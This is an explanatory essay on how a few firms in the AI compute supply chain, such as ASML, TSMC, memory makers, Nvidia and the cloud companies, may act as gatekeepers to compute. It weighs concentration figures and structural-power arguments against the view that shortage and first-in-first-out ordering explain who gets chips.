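# Private companies as gatekeepers to AI compute

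## AI compute and the companies it passes through

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, chips, or chip-hours (one chip used for one hour). Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and running it for the public takes additional ones. Very few organizations that build such models make their own chips from scratch. Most buy chips or rent time on them through a long supply chain, and several stages of that chain have only one, two or three suppliers.

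It is unclear who decides which organizations get to build capable AI. Suppliers may decide by choosing their customers and terms. Perhaps nobody really decides, because chips are scarce and go to whoever ordered early and can pay. Or governments may decide, and the companies carry out the decision. Weighing these views requires knowing which companies are in the supply chain and what each can do.

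### From the lithography machine to the rented hour

A small AI developer that wants 1,000 chips for thirty days needs 720,000 chip-hours (1,000 × 24 × 30). It will probably rent them from a cloud company and may never speak to anyone further back in the supply chain. But the chips exist and are available to rent only because of a series of earlier decisions.

The chain of companies starts with ASML, a Dutch firm that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, have no working version, according to the OECD survey *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. ASML can decide which chipmaker gets the next machine. It also owns a stake in the French model developer Mistral, at the other end of the chain.

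TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, uses those machines to make chips that other companies design. It produces silicon wafers, each carrying many copies of a processor. In 2024 TSMC's leadership said that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculation) used its technology. Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries, but engineers use a foundry's own development kit to fit each design to its process, so a customer in a dispute with TSMC cannot simply take the same design to Samsung. TSMC decides how many wafers each customer gets and when.

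A processor also needs data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of fast memory beside the processor, supplies that data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. They choose which chip designers to supply and how much of their factory capacity to give to HBM. When technical trouble delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's newest HBM in 2026, the company moved some capacity to ordinary memory, according to the market researcher TrendForce in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

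The processor and memory are still separate at this point. Joining them is called advanced packaging, and TSMC also does most of the CoWoS packaging that most accelerators need. Chips can be delayed at this step. *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from the American research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of September 2025, when some had finished wafers but no packaging or memory yet. Epoch AI's model dates the wafer to about twelve weeks before the chip is sold, and the packaging and memory to about eight weeks before.

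The company whose name is on the chip is its designer. Nvidia designs its chips, orders the parts and sells the finished product, but owns none of these factories. AMD does the same on a smaller scale, and Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and the Trainium. These four companies take the large majority of the world's CoWoS and HBM. Nvidia decides which buyers get its chips, and those buyers find it hard to switch because so much AI code relies on its software layer, CUDA. Google and Amazon have had to decide whether to sell their chips to outsiders at all. The OECD survey describes in-house chips like theirs as typically available only through the owner's cloud, but notes reports that Google was offering TPUs to other cloud companies.

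Before an accelerator can be used, a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro has to mount it in a machine with ordinary processors, storage, networking and cooling. Server makers can choose whose machines to build first, but a buyer who already has chips can usually find another assembler, so server makers have less control over who gets compute. The machines then go into a data center, where the operator decides which tenant gets the floor space and electricity. Utilities and grid operators also control access to electricity. A typical new American power plant now waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid.

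The last company in the chain is the cloud company, which rents out the chips. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Oracle is a growing fourth, with a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda, rent out AI chips and little else. A cloud company decides which customers to take, for how long and at what price. If it builds models itself, as Google does, it also decides how many chips to keep. Some companies in the chain also have financial ties to one another. Nvidia, for example, has invested in CoreWeave and promised to buy, through 2032, any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell.

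The developer's 720,000 chip-hours come out of whatever is left.

### How few companies there are

Piyush Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, has measured concentration at most of these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities apply to mergers (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The index is calculated by squaring each company's market share in percent and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

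In cloud computing, for example, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29% of spending in the third quarter of that year, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these shares are 841, 400 and 169, which add up to the paper's figure of 1,410. Akimitsu leaves out companies too small for the source to list separately, so his figures are lower bounds, but the omission makes little difference because a company with 2% of the market would add only 4 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, in this case about seven.

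| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, three companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company of three | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | about 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 1.0 |
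| AI accelerators | about 86%, one company | not given | not given |

The company with 86% of accelerators is clearly Nvidia. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of AI graphics chips at over 80%. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators because the only source is an analysts' estimate of the leader's share. But its index of 8,100 for packaging is just 90 squared, and the same method would give accelerators at least 7,396, which is 86 squared. The exact figure matters little because all of these estimates show a highly concentrated market.

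The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated since 2025. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports shares of 26%, 19% and 16% for the same three companies. These total 61%, and their squares sum to 1,293. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3%, and CoreWeave and the AI developer Anthropic have 2% each. In memory, chip designers still have the same three HBM suppliers to choose from, but the leader is losing share. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The investment bank Bernstein then estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung had passed SK Hynix in the third quarter, as 권 reports.

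The cloud row is the least reliable. It measures business spending on all cloud services, including hosting for shops and payroll systems, and it omits the accelerators that Google or Microsoft use for their own models. Akimitsu labels it a proxy for installed capacity. It could be far too high or far too low as a guide to who controls AI chips.

Economists have long warned against inferring power directly from market concentration, since a company may have a large share because it is better at the job. Akimitsu replies that deciding how widely to define the market, which complicates most such measurements, is hardly a problem when each market is a single manufacturing step that no user can avoid. That is mostly right, though Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, mention an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips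 without ASML's best machines, but much less efficiently. Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that customers have no other supplier, not that the supplier is free to choose among them.

The index also doesn't cover what kind of threat a dominant supplier poses, which Akimitsu addresses with a point from textbook economics. When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises by roughly the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 2% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only about 2%, which matters little to buyers. But if the input becomes unavailable, the chip can't be made. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal refined almost entirely in China. A company that controls a cheap, essential input therefore has far more to gain from threatening to cut off supply than from threatening to raise the price.

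### Why a company can withhold compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is much easier to control than the other two technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. They wrote mainly with governments in mind, but they also count decision-makers at AI companies as policymakers, and their argument applies to any company that holds chips.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has it can keep others from using it. A customer uses a rented chip by sending instructions over a network. The company that owns the building controls that network and can even cut the power. Compute is also rivalrous, because a chip working on one customer's job cannot work on another's at the same time. By contrast, once a researcher publishes an idea such as an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it and the author cannot take it back. The American government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method,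 in the 1970s and failed.

Large amounts of compute are also detectable. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A machine with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 machines draw about 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Because compute can be counted, it can also be rationed more precisely than talent or good ideas. If a supplier promises 5,000 chips of a known speed and delivers 3,000, both sides know the exact shortfall.

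These properties have limits, most of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and seeing a data center from above does not reveal what its chips are doing. Developers might also learn to spread training over many small sites, which would make it harder to detect. For suppliers, the most important limit is timing. A supplier that withholds chips before training can prevent a model from being made. But a trained model is a file that somebody can publish or steal, and by the paper's estimate a single copy runs on perhaps a few dozen chips. After that happens, withholding chips mostly limits how many people the model can serve.

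### What a gatekeeper can do

A gatekeeper is a party that others must go through to get something, and that can refuse them, delay them or set conditions. It must be hard to get around and have some freedom to choose how it treats them. A water company that must by law connect every house is not a gatekeeper because it can't refuse anyone, and neither is a corner shop, because customers it turns away can go to the next shop. Concentration figures are evidence only of how hard a company is to get around.

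A gatekeeper has four powers, which people often confuse. It can refuse to supply someone at all, ration supply by deciding who gets how much and when (the industry calls this allocation), set a price, or attach conditions that require the customer to do something besides pay.

Rationing may matter more from day to day than refusal, though refusal gets more attention. A supplier with 100 chips and orders for 150 must choose which orders to leave unfilled, even if it is willing to serve every customer. First come, first served is also a choice, and it favors companies that can afford to order years ahead. Delay also harms customers. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year, so a customer who waits six months for the current generation loses half the time before the next one comes out.

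A seller facing a shortage can raise the price until enough buyers give up, or hold the price down and choose among those who remain. Nvidia earns gross margins of over 70%, according to the OECD, so on average its customers pay more than three times what the goods cost Nvidia. These goods are not a cheap input with a small θ. Memory makers have signed long-term contracts that cap the price on about half of all purchases of DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Where the price is capped, sellers need another way to decide who gets the chips. Memory customers now compete more over securing supply than over price, according to an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint cited in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

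Conditions are the hardest of the four to judge. Large cloud companies often invest billions in AI developers, which agree to train and run their models on the investor's cloud. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Whether that was a condition or a bargain depends on what else Anthropic could have done, which outsiders can only guess at. Nvidia also asks its buyers for more than payment.

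Companies in the supply chain do not hold the four powers equally. ASML has the most complete monopoly, yet it would struggle to target a single AI developer because its machines make chips for thousands of customers it doesn't deal with directly. A cloud company has rivals, but it knows its customers by name and can cut one off the same day. Nvidia falls between them, with a market share near 86% and its own customer list. If private companies do pick who builds AI, chip designers and cloud companies are the most likely to do so.

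### Why outsiders rarely see the decision

Supply contracts are private, and no chip company publishes a list of who is waiting and in what order. If a sales manager tells a startup that nothing is available until spring, the startup cannot check whether that is true or whether a larger customer was told something different.

Even basic quantities have to be estimated. Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars rather than chips, so Epoch AI uses balance sheets and estimated part costs to infer how many components each designer used. It runs 10,000 simulated draws to gauge how far off the result might be. The result doesn't show which customers received the finished chips.

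*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to chart the dealings between companies. It used software to collect more than 13,000 public documents from the web, covering November 2022 to October 2026, and a language model to extract every relationship it found between two organizations. In the resulting map, TSMC is the most upstream supplier, and ties involving chips and computing are more concentrated than ties involving data or models, although the concentration index counts reported relationships, not money. About 80% of the recorded ties appear in a single document, so no other document in the collection can be used to check them. Accounts can conflict even when a deal is widely covered. Thirty-one documents discuss Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as of February 2026, but one describes a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and another,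 from the same day, describes a deal of roughly $20 billion.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset misses confidential deals. It misses refusals even more completely. A company that wins a large allocation of chips has every reason to announce it, while one that asked for chips and got none would rather its investors did not hear. The dataset has seventeen labels for relationships, including supply, investment and dispute, but none for a supplier's refusal to sell. Anyone who counts refusals from public documents will therefore count too few, with no good way of telling how many are missing.

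## The view that companies hold the power

Many people who study AI compute think its suppliers decide who gets to build AI. The economist Cecilia Rikap goes furthest. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) reports her view that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rule modern capitalism. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a narrower claim from 2023, that "with vanishingly few exceptions, every startup, new entrant, and even AI research lab" depends on those three companies for computing. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has made the fullest case that a few companies control AI compute.

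### Why developers depend on suppliers

In the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West call compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain" and argue that this affects which organizations can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. They reason that startups had few alternatives to the big cloud companies. In 2023 a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000, and the waiting list was long. A startup that couldn't afford a data center full of these servers had to rent from a cloud company or build its product on somebody else's model, which usually ran on one of the big clouds.

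Vipra and Myers West also think that concentration constrains the largest AI firms. According to the AI Now Institute, competition for data-center time between Google's two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, was the main reason they merged. Microsoft warned investors that its data centers depended on the supply of chips, and it reportedly rationed access to the chips it had. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, set up a for-profit partnership largely because it needed money for compute.

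These cases show that a lack of compute can reshape even rich organizations, but they are weaker evidence that concentration is to blame. Google's laboratories were competing for Google's own data centers, and no outside cloud company was turning them away. A sudden jump in demand would probably have caused delays in 2023 even if a hundred companies had made the chips.

The claim about what kind of AI gets built draws on the researcher Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the hardware people already have. Researchers neglected deep neural networks for years because the machines of the time ran them badly. Cloud companies that have paid for enormous data centers have good reason to promote the kinds of AI that will use all that capacity.

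Dependence can also build on itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which access to compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute argued that cloud companies benefit from this cycle through their partnerships with developers. OpenAI got Microsoft's computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, it committed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and promised Microsoft a share of its revenue (20% at the time of the report). OpenAI's success therefore helped pay for data centers that other developers might have to rent.

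But the bargain also gave OpenAI some power over Microsoft. By 2025 OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. A startup without a famous model has no comparable bargaining power. Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, call the big cloud companies a "choke point" in the economy but accept that a developer as advanced as OpenAI may have outsized power over its cloud partner.

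In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to undermine this account by releasing a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. The AI Now Institute replied that cloud companies benefit either way. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, people use them more, and cloud companies can serve them more cheaply. This may well be right about profits, but if compute were abundant, a cloud company could earn a fortune without having any say in who builds AI, since any developer it turned away could rent from a competitor.

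### Power without orders

Most of these writers think suppliers hold what the British scholar Susan Strange called structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done" (reprinted by Gwynn in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). Suppliers can hold it without constantly giving AI developers orders. In *States and Markets* (1988), Strange contrasted it with relational power, A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Germany had relational power over Sweden in 1940, when it got Sweden to let German troops cross Swedish territory. One of Strange's examples of structural power is the insurance market Lloyd's of London (in a chapter also published in Spanish as *El poder en la economía mundial*, 2025). Anyone who needs to insure a large risk has to accept the way Lloyd's and the big reinsurers do business, though nobody has ordered them to.

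Compute suppliers seem to have power of this kind. A laboratory planning its next model starts from the chips its cloud company expects to have and the software that runs on them. Microsoft presents new hardware and future plans at its yearly conference, Ignite, and Tan and Thelen describe how software companies that build on Microsoft's cloud take their cues from the conference. A developer could ignore those cues without breaking any rule, but its product might run badly.

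Strange thought that structural power came from control over security, production, credit or knowledge. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) proposes compute as a fifth source, or more precisely as something the other four increasingly need. Armies use AI to analyze intelligence, and lenders use it to score borrowers. Ereli also distinguishes the ability to use AI from the ability to produce it. A country may have excellent engineers and widespread smartphone use, yet have no influence over how the AI its citizens use is built or whether a foreign supplier cuts them off. This distinction is useful even though compute may not need a fifth category, since Strange's account of production already covers who decides how goods are made.

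However, structural power need not belong to companies. Ereli's top tier consists of two states, the United States and China. He describes three mechanisms for turning compute into leverage. Governments control two of them, export controls and diplomatic deals that include chips, while the third, the need for electricity and water, doesn't depend on anyone's decision. Strange herself thought that economic power was impossible without the legal and physical protection of a political authority. Bosoer (2026), in *Between retreat and return*, gives companies a larger role, arguing that control of cloud services lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google shape the conditions under which other firms develop AI, but she sees no clear sign that the state is retreating. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* treats the large technology companies and the American government as a ruling coalition.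 It considers this coalition, not the companies alone, able to subdue nearly every organization and nation that relies on AI.

### Governing by ownership

In *Infrastructural Ordering*, the legal scholar Moritz Schramm (2026) argues that some firms govern other people by owning what those people rely on. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea found that they had no Starlink connection in some areas. Musk later indicated that he had declined to activate the service there rather than switched it off. Schramm thinks the difference is secondary, because either way one man made a military decision for a country at war, with no government order.

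For Schramm, a large company has this kind of power only if its system meets three conditions: others must depend on it across several areas of life, they must find it very hard to replace, and its design must limit what they can do even if no one announces a rule. His examples include Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers and cloud services.

Cloud companies clearly meet the condition about dependence. Tan and Thelen report that when part of Amazon's cloud failed in December 2021, Netflix and Disney+ stopped working and two US airlines had to halt services. Cloud companies also meet the condition about design, since they can stop a customer's programs by closing the account.

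It is less clear whether customers can replace a cloud company. Tan and Thelen cite a 2019 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 81% of businesses used more than one cloud company. That is only mildly reassuring for AI developers, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of linked chips has far fewer alternatives than a shop moving its website.

Schramm also gives the clearest account of what happens to a customer that a company turns away. A government agency that withdraws a license must usually give reasons and hear the other side, but a company has no such duty by default. When people demanded justice from the East India Company, which ruled much of India, its executives used to reply that they were not a state. Competition and consumer choice are supposed to keep ordinary companies in check, but they work only if the customer can leave. The AI Now Institute therefore wants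 the law to bar compute providers from discriminating among customers.

### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out the argument in numbered steps, but most of what they say fits this version of it:

1. **Necessity.** Nobody can build capable AI without a large amount of compute.
2. **Few suppliers.** Only a few companies supply it, and a developer that one of them refuses can't easily get it from another.
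3. **Discretion.** Those companies choose whom to supply, and on what terms, by criteria of their own.
4. **No appeal.** A developer they refuse has nobody who can make them reconsider.

If all four are true, a few companies largely decide who can build capable AI.

Having few suppliers is not enough to make the second premise true. Suppose three cloud companies each reject one startup in five. If they decide independently, all three will reject only 8 startups in 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they use the same test, they will all reject the same 200. The share of developers that three suppliers exclude therefore depends on how similarly they choose.

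*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that suppliers choose independently. Cloud companies increasingly invest in, partner with and buy firms at every stage of the supply chain, instead of dealing with them at arm's length as they used to. CoreWeave looks like an alternative to the big clouds, but according to the AI Now Institute, the filings for its 2025 stock market listing showed that it depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its business. On the other hand, if what all the suppliers have in common is that they turn away customers who can't pay, as every seller does, the premise that they exercise discretion is doubtful.

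Each premise also needs its own evidence. If good chips are necessary, developers who lose access to them will fall behind, so the progress of Chinese AI companies under chip restrictions is a natural test. If those companies keep up by using better algorithms, the premise is too strong. The claim that there are few suppliers depends on how much memory, packaging and finished chips suppliers have already promised to other customers, because a second supplier whose output is sold out for two years is no help.

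Discretion is the hardest premise to establish. The best evidence would be a supplier passing over a customer who offered as much as the one it served, or cutting a customer off under its own policy. A company that refused Chinese customers before any law required it was making its own decision, while one that refused them afterward may only have been obeying the law. The fourth premise, about appeals, is too sweeping if even a few customers have gotten a court or regulator to restore their supply.

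### Does market share give a company a choice?

A company can sell most of the world's accelerators and still have little freedom to choose its customers. It may sell to whoever pays because its shareholders expect it to and its contracts require it to. If so, the figures on concentration support the second premise but have no bearing on the third.

In *Structural power*, Guzzini (1993) raised a more general version of this problem. He wanted to keep the word "power" for what agents do and to use "governance" for effects that no particular agent causes. He found that scholars were using "structural power" for three things: indirect institutional power, nonintentional power and impersonal power. All three have likely counterparts in compute. Nvidia limits its customers' options indirectly by designing software that works only with its own chips. Microsoft may order chips for its own use and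 unintentionally leave none for a university. Programmers learn Nvidia's software because other programmers already use it, without anyone having decided that they should. A company sets out to limit others' options only in the first case, and even there it isn't choosing which developers get chips.

One reply from defenders of the view is that a company's freedom to refuse customers matters even if the company never uses it. Vipra and Myers West report that startups often choose a cloud company based partly on whether it might compete with them, and that some chose Oracle because it didn't. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2023 that companies selling both compute and AI products "might use their power" to favor themselves and their partners. Fear of a supplier can change what a customer does. But if serving a customer and refusing one both count as signs of power, no evidence could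 count against the view. The startups that chose Oracle also had an alternative to cloud companies that might compete with them.

The other, much better reply is that a shortage forces a dominant supplier to choose which orders to fill. Vipra and Myers West mention TSMC's power to decide whose chips to make first, and describe how Nvidia handled the H100 shortage. Nvidia reportedly limited its allocations to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing their own chips, and favored smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, got early access in November 2022. Nvidia then invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which borrowed another $2.3 billion with its chips as collateral. Microsoft eventually signed a deal to rent chips from CoreWeave, potentially worth billions.

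If Nvidia had sold to whoever could pay the most, Microsoft would probably not have needed to do that. The evidence is imperfect, partly because the companies kept the allocations private and some of it comes from outside observers. All three big clouds also got H100s, so Nvidia was rationing the chips rather than refusing to sell them. Its motives were commercial, since it wanted more cloud companies to sell to and fewer competitors in chip design. But a seller with commercial motives still exercises discretion when it picks customers to shape the market it wants in five years. Here, though, Nvidia's choice gave startups more places to rent chips, which is the opposite of what people usually fear from a gatekeeper.

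## The view that shortage and ordinary commerce explain who gets chips

Chip suppliers deny that they decide who gets to build AI. They say that demand exceeds the world's capacity to make chips, and that customers get them in the order they asked, provided they can pay and have somewhere to put them. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told reporters in June 2026 that the growth of AI had left the whole supply chain "unprepared and unable to cope" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC was short of chipmaking equipment, and the equipment makers blamed a shortage of components.

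If this account is right, a startup that waits a year for chips does so because the queue is long, not because anyone decided to keep it out. The claim that suppliers choose customers by their own criteria would then be mostly false. Suppliers also expect the shortage to pass. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says no bottleneck in chip supply lasts longer than two or three years.

### Huang's rule

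Huang told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He didn't define "fairly", but he said that the cloud companies, which then made up 40% of Nvidia's data center business, knew its product plans and their own allocations in advance.

Huang was much more specific in Dwarkesh Patel's April 2026 podcast interview *Jensen Huang*. Patel suggested that Nvidia was known for dividing scarce chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda instead of selling to the highest bidder. Huang said the premise was wrong. He explained that Nvidia and the customer first agree on a forecast, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. The forecast doesn't reserve any chips, so the customer still has to send a purchase order, and Nvidia fills the orders "first in, first out". The one exception he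 gave was that if a customer's data center isn't finished, or the customer lacks some other component, "we might decide to serve another customer first", which keeps Nvidia's own output moving.

Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, calling that "a bad business practice". Nvidia sets a price that customers can accept or decline, and he said it keeps to that price even if demand "goes through the roof". He also disputed a story that Oracle's Larry Ellison and Elon Musk had begged him for chips over dinner. He said the dinner took place, but that the two men didn't beg and "just had to place an order".

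This rule is testable. If two customers have finished data centers, the one that ordered in March should get its chips before the one that ordered in May, even if the second is richer. But only Nvidia has the full list of order and delivery dates, so for now the evidence that it follows the rule is mostly its chief executive's word.

### What happens when the price is too low

At the market-clearing price, buyers want exactly as many units as the seller has. Below that price, they want more than the seller has, so something other than price has to determine who gets them.

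Suppose a seller has three racks of AI servers at $4 million each, and five buyers each want one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Buyer | Most it would pay | Place in queue | Site ready | Served by price | Served by queue | Served by readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | $9 million | 3rd | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Startup | $8 million | 5th | no | yes | no | no |
| Neocloud | $7 million | 2nd | yes | yes | yes | yes |
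| Bank | $6 million | 4th | yes | no | no | yes |
| University | $5 million | 1st | no | no | yes | no |

All five buyers want a rack at $4 million. If the seller raises the price to $6.5 million, the bank and the university drop out and the market clears. If the seller keeps the price at $4 million and serves the queue in order, the university gets a rack and the startup doesn't. If the seller serves only buyers with a finished site, the bank gets one and the university doesn't. Huang's rule, which combines the queue with readiness, gives the same result here as readiness alone, because Nvidia would pass over the university until its building was finished.

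The hyperscaler and the neocloud get racks under every rule. This supports the commercial account, because it means that a giant company receiving chips is no evidence that anyone favored it. The choice of rule affects only who gets the last rack, so it matters only for the smaller buyers. The startup would have paid twice the asking price for a rack, but it gets none under either the queue or the readiness test.

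The startup may still get some compute. The neocloud bought its rack for $4 million and can rent it out for as much as the startup will pay. Price then still determines who uses the chips, but through the rental instead of the original sale, and the neocloud keeps the profit the seller gave up. The seller collects $12 million for the three racks at $4 million each, when it could have collected $19.5 million at $6.5 million each. The $7.5 million difference goes to the buyers it chose, so a place near the front of the queue is worth money when a seller holds the price down.

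### Why a seller might leave the price alone

Nvidia nonetheless charges high prices. In the quarter it reported in August 2026, it had revenue of $96.2 billion and a gross margin of 75%, which implies prices four times cost. Prices that high can still be too low to clear the market. Huang told Patel, "We have a shortage of GPUs", meaning that buyers want more GPUs at Nvidia's prices than it can deliver.

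Huang says he doesn't charge more because he would rather be dependable. Customers plan data centers years ahead, and a supplier that raised its price whenever they were desperate would give them a strong reason to design their own chips, as several already do. Nvidia's relationship with TSMC works in a similar way. According to Huang, the two companies have done business for almost 30 years without a legal contract, relying instead on "rough justice", in which each sometimes gets the worse deal. That arrangement probably wouldn't survive if one side exploited every shortage.

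Nvidia also has to worry about inflated and duplicate orders. A customer that needs 1,000 chips but expects to receive half of what it asks for will sensibly order 2,000. It may also place a second order with AMD and cancel whichever arrives late. Robison reports that Huang needed customers to trust Nvidia to treat them evenhandedly, partly so that they wouldn't order more than they needed. The risk to Nvidia is large because it has to order parts long before it gets paid. By Patel's account, it had promised suppliers almost $100 billion for chip manufacturing, memory and packaging. If many of the orders behind those promises didn't reflect real demand, Nvidia would be stuck with the parts.

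A low price probably makes this problem worse, because buyers have a reason to hoard a chip that sells for less than they would pay. The rest of the procedure protects Nvidia by requiring a forecast, a firm order, and a building that someone can inspect. So the readiness test has a legitimate business purpose, whatever else it does.

A chip seller also has reason to fear depending on a few buyers. Auctions would tend to send chips to the richest customers, and by chip analyst Dylan Patel's figure, five hyperscalers already provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huang said that he goes out of his way not to pick winners because of Nvidia's own history. It began as one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, with a design he now calls "precisely wrong", and anyone ranking them would have put it near the bottom. His explanation sounds sincere, but it also suits Nvidia to have many customers,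 and in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Huang is paying to keep neoclouds in business for that reason.

### Do the prices really hold?

TSMC seemed to adopt the same policy in June 2026, though its CEO, C.C. Wei, promised less than one headline suggested. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*, reported in the headline that Wei had told shareholders he would keep prices stable. But when a shareholder asked whether TSMC could charge more, Wei answered, "I'd like to do that", according to Daily Sabah's *TSMC bets on further AI growth, signals interest in higher chip prices*. KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reported that he ruled out copying the memory makers with sudden increases of 400%, because customers' trust mattered more, though he envied their 80% margins.

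In July, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC would raise its base prices by 5% to 10% from the start of 2027. TSMC might add another 10% to 15% for orders beyond a customer's original forecast, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* (2026). A wafer that a customer hadn't forecast could then cost roughly 15% to 25% more than in 2026. TSMC wouldn't discuss the figures, but a spokesperson called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*.

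These are small increases for a company that can't meet demand. TechSpot says memory makers had quintupled their prices since the previous year. So Wei has broadly kept to what he said, and TSMC still can't be relying on price alone to decide who gets wafers. The surcharge does ration the last few orders by price, but it also rewards customers that can predict their needs a year or more ahead, or that can afford to forecast high.

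Huang's claim is harder to reconcile with the price increases that followed. In August 2026, the companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others told some of Nvidia's biggest customers that servers containing its chips would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*. The increases cover systems that ship from early 2027, including Nvidia's flagship Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell products, and vary with chip generation and the amount of memory. Ford and King's unnamed sources attribute the increases to the soaring cost of memory. Nvidia didn't respond to the reporters' questions.

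Huang said that a quote stands once Nvidia has given it. Ford and King's report doesn't contradict this, since the price increases may apply only to new quotes. Huang also said that others in the chip industry raise prices when demand is higher, "but we just don't". That now looks too strong. Memory is expensive largely because AI companies want so much of it, so demand for AI has raised the price of Nvidia's systems, even if it did so by raising Nvidia's costs.

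Nvidia's margins in 2027 should give some idea of whether it raised prices to pass on higher costs or to take advantage of a shortage. At a 75% margin, every $100 of sales includes $25 of costs. If Nvidia raised its price by $15 only to cover higher costs, those costs must have risen 60%, from $25 to $40, and its margin would fall to about 65%. If it kept its margin at 75%, a 15% rise in costs would be enough to explain the same increase, and Nvidia would earn 15% more profit on each sale. This test is rough because a server's price also includes other companies' parts and profits.

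### Whom a neutral rule favors

Even if Nvidia follows Huang's rule exactly, the rule often favors large buyers, although size isn't one of its criteria. To have a site ready, a buyer needs land, a grid connection and enough credit to put up a building before the chips inside it earn anything. A hyperscaler with dozens of projects under way can usually find one that is ready, while a startup with a single site can lose its turn because a utility is running late.

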